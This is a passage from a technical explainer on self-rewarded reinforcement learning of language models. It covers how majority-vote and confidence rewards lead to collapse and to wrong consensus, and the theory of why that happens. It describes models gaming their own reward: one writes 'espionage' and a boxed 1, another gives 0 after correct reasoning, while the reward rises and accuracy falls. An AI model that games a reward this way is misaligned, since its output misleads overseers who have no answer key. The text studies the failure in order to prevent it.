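# Self-rewarded training of language models: does greater capability delay collapse or hide it?

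## What is self-rewarded training, and how does it fail?

Self-rewarded training is reinforcement learning in which a language model's reward comes from its own outputs, with no correct answers supplied. A solution earns a high reward if it agrees with the model's other solutions to the same problem, or if the model produced it with high confidence. Most experiments use mathematics problems because a program can easily compare their final answers. In a typical run, accuracy rises at first, sometimes as fast as it would with an answer key, but later falls while the reward keeps rising.

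Self-rewarded training responds to a shortage of correct answers and working tests. The standard way to train reasoning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs one or the other for every training problem. People have to supply them, and may have none for problems beyond human expertise. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that superhuman performance will eventually require models to judge their own work. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) start from the same shortage in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* So the models that would need self-rewarded training most are stronger than the ones in these experiments, which makes it important to know how the failure changes as models improve.

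### Training with and without an answer key

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts at the same problem usually give different solutions. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling several solutions, scoring each one, and adjusting the model's parameters to make the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable. With an answer key, the score is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

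The update depends on how each solution's reward compares with the rest of its group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Solutions with a positive result become more probable, and those with a negative result become less probable. If every solution in the group gets the same reward, all the results are zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

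Shafayat and colleagues give this example problem: how many positive perfect squares less than 2023 are divisible by 5? Since 44² is 1936 and 45² is 2025, the roots run from 1 to 44. A square is divisible by 5 only when its root is, so the roots that qualify are 5, 10, 15, ..., 40, and the answer is 8. A solver who mistakenly includes 45 gets 9, and one who forgets the divisibility condition gets 44.

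Suppose a model samples eight solutions to a problem, and their final answers are 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 44. An answer key gives the first five a reward of 1 and the other three 0. The average is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so GRPO assigns roughly +0.77 to each correct solution and −1.29 to each wrong one. Without the key, the program treats the most frequent answer, 8, as correct and uses it as a pseudo-label. The majority-vote reward is 1 for each solution that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for the rest. Here the rewards and the update are the same as with the key. The vote adds almost no computation, since the algorithm had to sample the group anyway.

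The scheme can improve a model because a vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. In the example, one sample has a five-in-eight chance of being right, and the vote is right. Shafayat and colleagues found that voting was more accurate than single attempts on three of their test sets before any training. Rewarding agreement with the vote makes individual solutions match it more often, which raises average accuracy.

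A second family of rewards uses confidence instead of agreement. The entropy reward is higher when, on average over the solution, the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates. The self-certainty reward is higher the further those probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. These rewards don't require a final answer that a program can extract and compare, so in principle they can be used for tasks where voting is awkward.

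### Four measures that can come apart

To see whether self-rewarded training is working, researchers withhold the answer key from the model and use it only for monitoring. Label accuracy is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is the true answer. Reward accuracy is the share of sampled solutions that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from the true answer. The majority-vote reward, which the model is trained on, is the average reward the samples receive from the vote, and the true reward is the average they would have received from the answer key. The table applies all four measures to the problem about squares, with different invented groups of eight samples.

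| Final answers in the group | Pseudo-label | Label accuracy | Majority-vote reward | True reward | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 five times, 9 twice, 44 once | 8 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 9 four times, 8 three times, 44 once | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 9 eight times | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 twice, 8 once, five other wrong answers once each | 9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

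When 9 beats 8 by four votes to three, the update makes the four wrong solutions more probable and the three correct ones less probable. Only the solution ending in 44 is rewarded correctly. If training continues in that direction, every solution in the group eventually ends in 9. The majority-vote reward is then perfect and the true reward is zero, but a researcher without the answer key sees only the majority-vote reward.

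The scattered group's pseudo-label is also wrong, but five of its eight solutions give other wrong answers, so they don't match it and correctly receive no reward. A wrong pseudo-label does more damage the more the errors agree. This matters for stronger models, whose errors might be fewer and more alike.

### The experiments of Shafayat and colleagues

In the founding demonstration, Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. At each step they drew 16 problems and sampled 32 solutions to each. They used RLOO, an algorithm related to GRPO that compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. The problems came from three collections: 12,000 from MATH, a standard set of competition-style questions; 919 from the AIME, an American high-school contest, for the years up to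 2023; and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mainly from a competition-training website. For each collection, they trained one copy of the model with majority votes and another with true answers, then tested both on recent AIME and AMC contests that neither had trained on.

On MATH and AIME, training on the vote did about as well as training on true answers. Its best result on all three collections was roughly double the base model's accuracy. On DAPO, accuracy rose at about the same rate as with true answers, peaked between 400 and 600 steps at around 75% of the final accuracy from training on true answers, and then dropped. The run with true answers kept improving slowly. Accuracy on MATH also collapsed noticeably after more than two passes through the data.

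The collapse on DAPO was abrupt. The majority-vote reward and the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved from the base model's, both jumped at the same moment as test accuracy fell. By step 1,200 the model answered 1 to every problem. Before training, it had begun to work sensibly through the problem about perfect squares, but now it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. Other responses were strings of unrelated tokens with the same ending. The paper's explanation is that the reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives one fixed answer to every problem gets the maximum reward.

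Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different pre-training, stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on AIME, but still collapsed on DAPO.

Three remedies helped, though each has a catch:

- Early stopping works because accuracy peaks at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample, 1% of DAPO in their case, is enough to find the moment to stop. It does bring back some of the labels that the method was meant to do without.
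- Votes taken once from the untouched base model, and then kept fixed, made training much more stable at comparable accuracy. Whatever errors that first vote contained stay in the labels, however. The result also suggests that updating the votes as the model changes brings little benefit and some of the danger.
- Training only on the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse through three full passes and reached about the accuracy that true answers gave on the whole collection. This held even when the authors chose the easy problems by how strongly the base model's samples agreed, which takes no labels. The same easy problems, selected with the 7B model, also kept the 14B model from collapsing.

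Training succeeded on easy problems, but the majority-vote reward quickly settled around 0.9, which left the model with little to learn from. The authors suspect that this is why the model did not go on to exploit the reward, and they allow that it could still collapse with more training. The result still links collapse to problem difficulty. They suggest that on hard problems, it is easier for a model to abandon what it knows and become consistent than to learn the solutions.

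They also trained directly on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 test set, without using the answers. Accuracy levelled off but did not fall, even though the model had settled on a single response to nearly every problem by the end. They conjecture that with so few problems, each one reaches a stable vote, after which the updates stop. A model's responses to each problem can therefore become unanimous without the crash seen on DAPO.

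### The rise and fall in a smaller model

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same DAPO collection (DAPO-17k in their paper). They used GRPO with eight samples per problem and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early on, training with majority votes matched or beat training with true answers on all three tests. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy both declined.

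The paper tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse by tuning the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, and the number of samples, across five different self-generated rewards. Some choices greatly changed when accuracy fell, but almost none prevented the fall. With everything that had helped combined, collapse still came at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. This is good evidence that tuning doesn't remove the problem for this model. But runs on one small model aren't enough to show that collapse is as inevitable for every model as the paper's wording suggests.

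The five rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded slowly and completed one pass without collapsing. Rewarding the total probability of a solution made solutions shorter and shorter, because that probability is a product over tokens and each extra token lowers it. Both versions of the entropy reward led to repetition, because the score is averaged over tokens and a model can improve it by padding its text with tokens it is sure of.

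*Co-rewarding* (2025), which proposes a more stable reward, reports a similar pattern from separate runs. All three of its self-rewarding baselines collapsed, both on MATH and on a DAPO set of about 14,000 problems. The entropy run repeated a few tokens until it hit the length limit. The majority-vote run drifted to short outputs, and in the paper's printed example the reasoning is correct to the end but the boxed answer is 0. Because the vote counts only the boxed answer, the text before it can stay coherent instead of turning into noise as it did for Shafayat and colleagues.

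Step counts from these papers aren't directly comparable. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their 7B model peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before finishing one pass through DAPO. The 1.7B model lasted about four passes in its most stable configuration. This doesn't show that smaller models last longer, because the algorithm, the number of samples and the amount of tuning also differed.

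### Two failures and two forecasts

In same-answer collapse, a model gives the same answer, such as 1, to every question. Anyone can detect this without an answer key by listing the final answers to a hundred unrelated problems. Wrong consensus is agreement on an incorrect answer specific to one problem, such as a unanimous 9 for the squares problem. Listing the answers does not reveal this failure because they still vary from problem to problem, and the reasoning may also read well.

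Wrong consensus can develop without any fall in accuracy. Suppose that, on 1,000 problems, an average sample is right 55% of the time and the majority vote is right on 700. If training makes the model unanimous on every problem without changing any vote, the majority-vote reward climbs to 1, and the true reward rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and stays there. The accuracy curve looks like that of a successful run that has levelled off, but the model now gives the same wrong answer every time on 300 problems, including some where a minority of its samples used to be right. Same-answer collapse on all 1,000 problems would take the true reward to nearly zero. Falling accuracy is therefore a reasonable warning of same-answer collapse but a poor way to detect wrong consensus. It doesn't fully separate the two, because wrong consensus could also lower accuracy if errors learned on some problems spread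 to others.

One forecast is that greater capability delays collapse. A stronger model starts with more correct votes, so more of its early updates reinforce correct answers. If hard problems cause collapse because answering them consistently is easier than solving them, a model that finds the same problems easier should collapse later. The most direct support comes from He and colleagues, who conclude that the timing of collapse depends mainly on the model prior (what the model brings to training), above all on how well its confidence tracks correctness. However, the 14B model's failure on DAPO shows that the delay may be too short to matter.

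The other forecast is that greater capability hides the failure. A weak model's errors are scattered, so a wrong answer rarely wins a vote by much. As a model improves, its careless mistakes disappear first, and the remaining errors may come from persuasive reasoning that many samples repeat. The vote then rewards a specific, plausible wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proposition that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. Neither finding settles the forecast, because the proposition doesn't establish how often the most likely answer is wrong, and the observation concerns harder tasks rather than stronger models. But people do give stronger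 models harder tasks, and answer keys are harder to get for those tasks.

The first forecast is mainly about same-answer collapse and the second mainly about wrong consensus, so both could be true. A strong model might train for ten times as long before it starts answering 1 to everything, and during that time come to give the same wrong answers to particular questions consistently. Both forecasts could also be false, and evidence for one is little evidence for or against the other.

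### What "more capable" can mean

Researchers call one model more capable than another for at least three reasons, and the forecasts may hold for only some of them. The model may have more parameters, it may have had better training at the same size (for instance, more text or a later stage of practice on worked solutions), or it may score higher on the task in question. These differences often occur together, and comparisons between published models tend to mix them. For example, Qwen3-14B-Base has twice the parameters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it also had different pre-training and lacks the smaller model's specialisation in mathematics.

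Accuracy on the task depends on the problems as much as on the model. Shafayat and colleagues raised accuracy just by discarding the harder two-thirds of the DAPO dataset, and collapse did not appear within their training budget.

Two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much they improve from training on their own majority votes. Suppose each gets 60% of its samples right. The first is right in about 60% of its attempts at every problem, and its wrong answers vary. With enough samples, its majority vote is correct on almost every problem, so training on those votes can raise its accuracy close to 100%. The second is always right on 60% of the problems and repeats a single wrong answer on each of the others. Its majority-vote reward is already perfect, though its true reward is 0.6, so training on its own votes will correct none of its errors.

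## Why does training on majority votes strengthen whatever answer the model already prefers?

The most frequent answer in a group of samples is usually the one the model was already most likely to give. Rewarding that answer makes it more probable, so it tends to win the next vote by a wider margin. A short calculation for a single problem shows the result of this feedback and why a model's accuracy doesn't determine it.

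### Two answers and three samples

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) works through a problem with only two possible answers, X and Y. The model gives X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p. Training adjusts the logit z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the answers are equally likely and positive when X is more likely.

At each update, the program draws three answers and rewards those that match the majority. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, multiplies each answer's reward by the rate at which that answer's log-probability changes with z, then averages the three products. The rate is 1 − p for X and −p for Y, so rewarding an X raises z and rewarding a Y lowers it.

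Consider one of the three samples. It is X with probability p, and it then earns the reward unless both of the others are Y, which happens with probability (1 − p)². X therefore contributes p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] to the expected update. By the same reasoning, Y contributes −p(1 − p)[1 − p²]. Adding the two gives

F(z) = p(1 − p)[p² − (1 − p)²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor p(1 − p) is always positive, so the direction of the expected update depends only on whether p is above or below 0.5. At p = 0.6 the expected update is 0.048. With a step size of 1, that raises z from 0.405 to 0.453 and p to 0.611, and the next update starts from this stronger preference. At p = 0.4 the expected update is −0.048, so the model moves towards Y at the same rate. The expected update is zero only at p = 0.5, and later updates amplify any small move away from that point. When p is near 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is tiny,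 so the preference barely changes.

If the model is trained on an answer key instead and X is correct, the same calculation gives an expected update of p(1 − p), which always favours X. Voting multiplies that update by 2p − 1. The two updates are almost identical when the model is nearly sure of the correct answer. Around p = 0.5 the voting update is close to zero, and below 0.5 it moves the model away from X.

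These are averages, and individual updates vary a lot. At p = 0.6, three samples still produce a majority for Y about 35% of the time, so a problem that starts close to 0.5 can cross it by chance. Larger groups make this rarer and strengthen the expected push. At p = 0.6, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.2 for three samples, while the corresponding factor for 31 samples is about 0.73. That fits a result from He and colleagues, whose majority-vote runs collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Ding finds that the expected update keeps the same sign for every group of three or more, and also under GRPO.

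### Any number of answers

He and colleagues derive a more general result for training that penalises the model for drifting from a reference model. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, so a larger β means a stronger penalty. A standard formula gives the model that maximises this objective: multiply the reference probability of each solution by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. With the majority-vote reward, this multiplies the weight of the majority solutions by e^(1/β) and leaves the other weights alone. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

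p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(1/β). Real training takes a single gradient step between votes, which moves p only part of the way to p*, so one update multiplies the odds by at most this factor.

Their Theorem 1 states that repeating the process drives the majority answer's probability to 1, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the distance to p*. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that won the first vote. The solutions that lead to this answer keep their original proportions relative to each other, so the model's reasoning can still vary.

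The derivation resets the reference to the current model at every update, so the factors of e^(1/β) compound. Many training runs instead penalize drift from the original base model throughout, so the optimum applies the factor only once and p stops short of 1. This difference matters little when the penalty is weak. He and colleagues tried β = 0.005, which makes the factor e^200, so applying it even once would put practically all the probability on the majority answer. In their runs, adding this penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

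The assumption that the same answer always wins is strong, since it is close to the conclusion itself. It is reasonable for very large groups, because an answer that keeps gaining probability also keeps its lead. In a test on four problems using 1,024 samples, far more than the eight normally used for training, the winning answer never changed. The winning answers had probabilities between 11% and 22% after five steps, and all four were above 98% after 50. So an answer with a low probability can come to dominate, provided that no other answer is more common.

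A further experiment kept the votes fixed by sampling eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, then making 1,024 updates using only those solutions and their original rewards. The majority-vote reward reached 1, as the theory implies, but accuracy on the AIME and AMC tests fell to zero. Theorem 1 doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. It describes the model settling on the majority answer to each problem, which would do no harm where that answer was right. For accuracy to fall to zero, training on some problems must damage the answers to others.

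*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reaches the same conclusion about single problems with a shorter proof. The proof assumes that every possible output has its own adjustable logit, that the drift penalty is small, and that the answer that wins the vote is the model's most likely answer. Each update then raises the log-probability of that answer, which can never exceed zero, so the log-probability must converge. Its limit is zero because, with separate logits, the upward push disappears only when the probability reaches 1. Separate logits are the least realistic assumption, since a real network uses the same parameters for every problem.

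### Why accuracy does not settle the outcome

Two hypothetical models work on the same problem. Model A gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Model B gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 55%. Model B is more accurate, but its most likely answer is wrong, while Model A's is right.

The next table shows what happens if each update doubles the odds of the most likely answer. For Model A, the probability of the most likely answer is also the model's accuracy.

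| Updates | Model A: accuracy | Model B: accuracy | Model B: probability of its most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 46% | 29% | 71% |
| 2 | 63% | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 77% | 9% | 91% |
| 5 | 93% | 2% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Model A overtakes Model B after one update. Yet Model B agrees with itself more strongly from start to finish.

The contrast between the two models is weaker when each vote uses few samples. With eight samples and ties broken at random, Model A's vote picks the correct answer about 52% of the time and each of the seven wrong answers about 7% of the time. Model B's vote is correct about 39% of the time. Early in training, both models would therefore receive many updates away from the answer they eventually settle on. But Model A's mistaken votes are split between seven answers, so no wrong answer gains much of an advantage. Model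 B's mistaken votes all favour the same answer, and they outnumber its correct votes.

If training on one problem had no effect on the others, a model's accuracy after long training would equal the share of problems on which its most likely answer was right at the start. Labels chosen by majority vote over a very large number of sampled answers would have the same accuracy. To win the vote, the correct answer needs more than 50% of the probability if all the model's errors fall on one rival answer, but only more than 12.5% if they are spread evenly over seven.

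Greater capability therefore helps this kind of training when it makes the correct answer more likely than any wrong answer. But if an improvement turns Model A into Model B, the benchmark score on such problems rises by half, and majority-vote training then takes it to zero, when it would have taken Model A's score to 100%. We can't work out from the mathematics how often real improvements look like this, so someone has to measure it.

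### Twenty-five problems trained one at a time

He and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They picked 25 problems at random from the 500-problem MATH500 test set and trained the model on each one separately for 100 epochs. The reward was one of the two entropy rewards, the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it produces by always choosing the most probable next token.

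Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, a net gain of one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it started with, right or wrong.

The two corrections largely fit the pattern of training strengthening an existing preference. In both, the greedy answer began wrong, but the sample with the highest reward was usually correct during training. This can happen because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't necessarily produce the most probable complete solution. The model already assigned higher confidence to correct solutions than to the one it reached greedily, and training changed the greedy answer to match. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the highest-reward sample kept switching between correct and incorrect answers, so training didn't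 consistently favor either.

This is decent evidence that training mostly amplifies existing preferences, but it comes from a single small model. With three changes in 25, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The experiment used a confidence reward, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover. The paper extends its argument to several such rewards, including this one, but describes the extension as a proof sketch that needs further technical conditions.

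### How sharpening can improve a model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how strengthening a model's existing preferences can improve it, since training without outside feedback can't create information that the model lacks. They propose that models contain knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't reliably bring out. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, where the self-reward measures the model's own certainty. Sharpening improves the model if the responses it is most certain of are also its best ones.

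The knowledge is hard to extract because scoring a response is much easier than finding the best one. A model can quickly calculate the probability of any response, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method is efficient for every model and prompt. Drawing many responses and keeping the one with the highest score approximates this search. Sharpening does the search during training so that the model can later produce such responses directly.

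In their theory, Huang and colleagues use the log-probability of the whole response under the base model as the self-reward. The KL-regularised optimum is then the base model's distribution with each response's probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. At β = 1, a response that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single most likely response.

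Majority voting pools every solution with the same final answer, whereas a confidence reward based on the log-probability of whole solutions scores each one separately. Suppose a model has one wrong solution with a probability of 2% and 300 differently worded correct solutions with a probability of 0.1% each. The confidence reward favours the wrong solution because no correct solution is as likely. A vote favours the correct answer, which has a total probability of 30%, as long as no wrong answer has more. The answer the model "prefers" therefore depends on the reward, and the same model can have a good prior for voting but a bad one for confidence.

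Their experiments support the idea that the responses a model is more certain of are often better. Across seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest log-probability, which often beat greedy decoding. On MATH, correct responses from one of the models, Phi3.5-Mini, had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning models on the selected responses also improved their performance. These results are averages over many prompts, though, so a model could still be confidently wrong on a substantial minority of them.

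The theory also includes a condition that Huang and colleagues call coverage, which means that the base model gives high-quality responses enough probability for sampling to find them. They prove that fine-tuning on the best samples works when coverage is sufficient, and that reinforcement learning can work without sufficient coverage if the algorithm deliberately explores unusual responses. Standard majority-vote training only samples from the current model. A correct answer that never appears in any group never receives a reward, so the vote can't directly make it more likely.

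### Can training beat the model's own vote?

If training only made a model settle on its original majority answer to each problem, its single attempts could become as accurate as the base model's vote but no more accurate. He et al. tested this limit by training two Qwen2.5-Math models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for 100 epochs, using majority votes instead of correct answers. They compared the trained models' average accuracy over 32 attempts with the accuracy of the untrained models' votes.

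| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, vote over 8 samples | 37.2% | 45.7% |
| Base model, vote over 32 samples | 38.4% | 49.2% |
| Base model, vote over 1,024 samples | 37.3% | 50.8% |
| Trained model, average single attempt | 48.9% | 68.1% |

After training, the 7B model's single attempts scored 17 points above its original majority vote, or about five more problems out of 30. The base model's vote had almost stopped improving by 1,024 samples, so a larger vote would not have closed the gap. Training therefore does more than make a model agree with its first vote. On some problems, the correct answer must have become much more likely relative to the answer that originally won, which can't happen under Theorem 1's assumption that the winner never changes.

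This could happen in at least two ways. Training on one problem may improve the model's reasoning on another, and so change its vote there. In small groups of samples, a correct minority answer may also win the vote by chance often enough to become the most common answer, as might happen for Model B, whose eight-sample vote is right 39% of the time. The 1.5B model's vote became slightly less accurate as the number of samples rose from 32 to 1,024, which suggests that it had some problems of this type. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

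He and colleagues conclude that the training genuinely improves the model's abilities and lets it solve more problems. That describes the scores fairly, but it is compatible with the claim that sharpening adds no new information. A vote counts only the most common answer, and the correct answer may have been the second or third most common among the 1,024 samples. Success on problems for which the base model almost never produced the correct answer, however many times it tried, would be stronger evidence of new information, but the comparison with the vote can't show this.

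The test is also narrow, since it used the same 30 problems for both training and evaluation. Both models belong to the Qwen family, and elsewhere the paper gives possible data contamination as a reason for including other families in its comparisons. If a model had seen some of these problems during its original training, self-rewarded training might be recovering answers it had partly memorised.

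The larger model gained 17 points over its own majority vote, and the smaller one gained 12. Relative to their starting votes, though, the gains were similar, at 34% and 31%, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

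## Why can every problem end up with the same answer, and does initial confidence prevent it?

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of weak rewards, includes two solutions from step 846 of a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on science problems. One problem asks how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration, and the other asks for the top speed of a wheel that a constant torque drives against friction. The model's reasoning reaches the correct results, 68.4 g and τ₀/k (the torque divided by the friction coefficient), but it gives 0 as its final answer to both. It still earns the full majority-vote reward because its other samples also end in 0. Accuracy in that run had improved at first and then collapsed after 500 steps.

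The single-problem theory doesn't explain this. It predicts that the model will settle on whichever answer it favoured at the start for each problem, but the model is unlikely to have favoured 0 for an exercise where its reasoning still arrives at 68.4 g after 846 steps. The theory also gives no reason for the model to settle on the same answer to two unrelated problems. A preference must be carrying over from one problem to another, most likely through the network's parameters, which all the problems share.

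### A push that every problem feels

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, attribute this collapse to the way training reinforces the final answer. They trained models on 7,500 MATH problems and counted the distinct final answers in each batch. As accuracy collapsed under majority voting, the count fell rapidly until all problems within a batch, and even across batches, received the same answer. Rewarding a solution makes its answer tokens more probable, and a token such as 0 can be given as the answer to any problem.

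Their remedy leaves the answer tokens out of the update, so the reward can change only the reasoning and formatting around them. Training then stayed stable on all three models they tried, which had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to an answer's share of the samples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the tokens. Still, the diagnosis fits the science example, where the reasoning stayed intact and only the boxed answer went wrong.

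Ding puts the idea into a model simple enough to solve. There are N training problems, each with the same two possible answers, X and Y. The logit of problem i, which is positive when the model favours X, is

z_i = u_i + λv.

The parameter u_i is specific to problem i, while v is shared by all problems and acts as a general bias towards X. The coupling λ sets how much a change in v moves each logit. In a language model, v could represent a bias towards a particular number, a tendency to give short answers, or the output bias of one answer token.

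Training adjusts v and all the u_i together. With step size η, an average update changes the logit of problem i by

(η/N)·F(z_i) + ηλ²·⟨F⟩.

F is the single-problem drift, p(1 − p)(2p − 1) for groups of three samples, and ⟨F⟩ is its average over all N problems. The first term is the problem's own sharpening, which shrinks as N grows because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term is the shared push, which doesn't shrink because every problem contributes to v. The coupling is squared because it acts twice, once when a problem's gradient moves v and again when v moves the logits.

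### The unstable window

Suppose half the problems favour X and half favour Y, all equally strongly, so that their logits are +a and −a. Ding calls a the initial confidence. The two halves pull v in opposite directions with equal force, so ⟨F⟩ is zero and each problem sharpens as if it were alone.

Suppose chance variation in the samples shifts v so that every logit moves 0.1 towards X. If a is 0.5, the problems that favour X now have a logit of 0.6 and pull v towards X with a drift of 0.067. Those that favour Y have a logit of −0.4, which is closer to an even split, so they pull v towards Y with a drift of only 0.047. The net pull is towards X, so v moves further that way and the imbalance grows.

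If a is 2, the same nudge fades. Problems where the model favours X now have a logit of 2.1 and push v up with a strength of 0.076, because the model is so nearly certain that there is little left to reinforce. Those where it favours Y are at −1.9 and push v down with a strength of 0.084, so v returns towards zero. The behaviour changes at a logit of ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32, where the favoured answer has a probability of 79% and F reaches its maximum, F* ≈ 0.096. A common nudge grows while the problems' logits are within ±1.32 and shrinks once they are outside that range. Larger groups narrow the range. Under GRPO the limit falls to 1.17 with eight samples and 1.01 with 16, so with 16 samples a probability of 73% is enough to be outside it.

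### A race with a critical number of problems

A growing push doesn't necessarily change any answers, because every problem is also sharpening and will eventually leave the window. Whether the push becomes large enough in time depends on two rates. Sharpening raises a at the rate (η/N)·F(a). A common shift w in the logits grows at the rate ηλ²·F′(a)·w, where F′ is the slope of F. Dividing the second rate by the first removes time from the calculation, and adding up the growth from the initial confidence to the edge of the window multiplies w by e^Λ, where

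Λ = λ²N·ln[F*/F(a)].

Doubling the number of problems doubles the time that each one spends in the window. The shared push grows just as fast as before, so it has twice as long to compound. Let δ be the size of the initial imbalance caused by sampling noise. The push is large enough to flip the problems on the losing side once δ·e^Λ reaches about 1, which happens at a critical number of problems

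N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²·ln[F*/F(a)]).

With more problems than this, all of them converge to the same answer. With fewer, each keeps its own.

With λ and δ fixed, raising a from 0.5 to 1.0 increases F(a) from 0.0576 to 0.0909. The logarithm in the denominator then falls from 0.514 to 0.057, so N_c grows about ninefold, even though the probability of the favoured answer rises only from 62% to 73%. N_c grows this much because 73% is close to the edge of the window, where the shared push has almost no time left to grow.

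Ding checked the formula by simulating the model with real sampling and voting. The table uses λ = 0.1 and replaces ln(1/δ) with 2.64, a constant fitted to the simulations.

| Initial confidence a | Probability of favoured answer | ln[F*/F(a)] | N_c from the formula | N_c in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 54% | 1.64 | 160 | 189 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.514 | 510 | 536 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.057 | 4,600 | not run |
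| 1.1 | 75% | 0.026 | 10,300 | 8,740 |
| above 1.32 | above 79% | none | no collapse | no collapse |

The formula fits well for one so simple. In the simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of the problems. Above the threshold, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. For the last row, Ding trained populations with values of *a* between 1.4 and 2.0 on up to 16,384 problems, in some cases for ten times as long as usual, and the answer did not change on any of them.

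The coupling has a similarly large effect. Reducing λ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the threshold from 60 problems to 5,750. Average confidence is a poor guide to the risk of collapse. Ding simulated a population in which 70% of the problems were safely outside the window, at a = 2, and the other 30% were very uncertain, at 0.3. It still collapsed, but only once there were about 14,700 problems. So a model that is sure of most of its training set could still be at risk from the rest if the set is large enough.

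In simulation, raising the group size from 3 to 16 increased the threshold from 548 problems to 1,557, which makes large groups look safer. But in He and colleagues' experiments on language models, larger groups collapsed sooner. The two results are compatible if both runs were far above the threshold, since the stronger drift of a large group would then cause the same failure sooner. Even so, the theory is not a reason to prefer large groups.

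### The number of problems in a real language model

The theory was meant to explain an experiment on dataset size. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on random subsets of DAPO-17k containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run used 32 problems per step for 600 steps, so the amount of training was the same. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the majority-vote reward rose while correctness fell. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed while the 512-problem runs always did.

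The 32-problem runs reached near-perfect agreement and kept a high true reward, so unanimity alone doesn't cause the harm. In the run on the largest set, the model saw about 19,200 problems over 600 steps, or each of the 16,384 little more than once. It had no chance to memorise wrong votes for individual problems, so the harm must have come through whatever the problems share.

He and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call localised overfitting. They propose that a small set lets the model adjust to individual problems without altering its general behaviour, while a large one forces changes throughout the network. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. The model therefore moved less on the small set, but this doesn't explain why, and a twofold difference is small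 compared with the difference in outcome. Ding's account gives a reason and also predicts that the threshold should shift with initial confidence. The experiment can't test that prediction because it used one model and one source of problems. It also tracked rewards rather than the variety of answers, so it doesn't establish that the failure above 512 problems was same-answer collapse.

Better evidence on confidence comes from Shafayat and colleagues' 7B model, which avoided collapse on the easiest third of DAPO. That subset has about 5,800 problems, more than ten times the size at which the 1.7B model failed. The problems were chosen by how much the base model's own answers agreed, which is close to selecting for high a. The models and settings differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a large training set is safe if the model starts out confident on it, as the theory predicts.

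### A small Transformer

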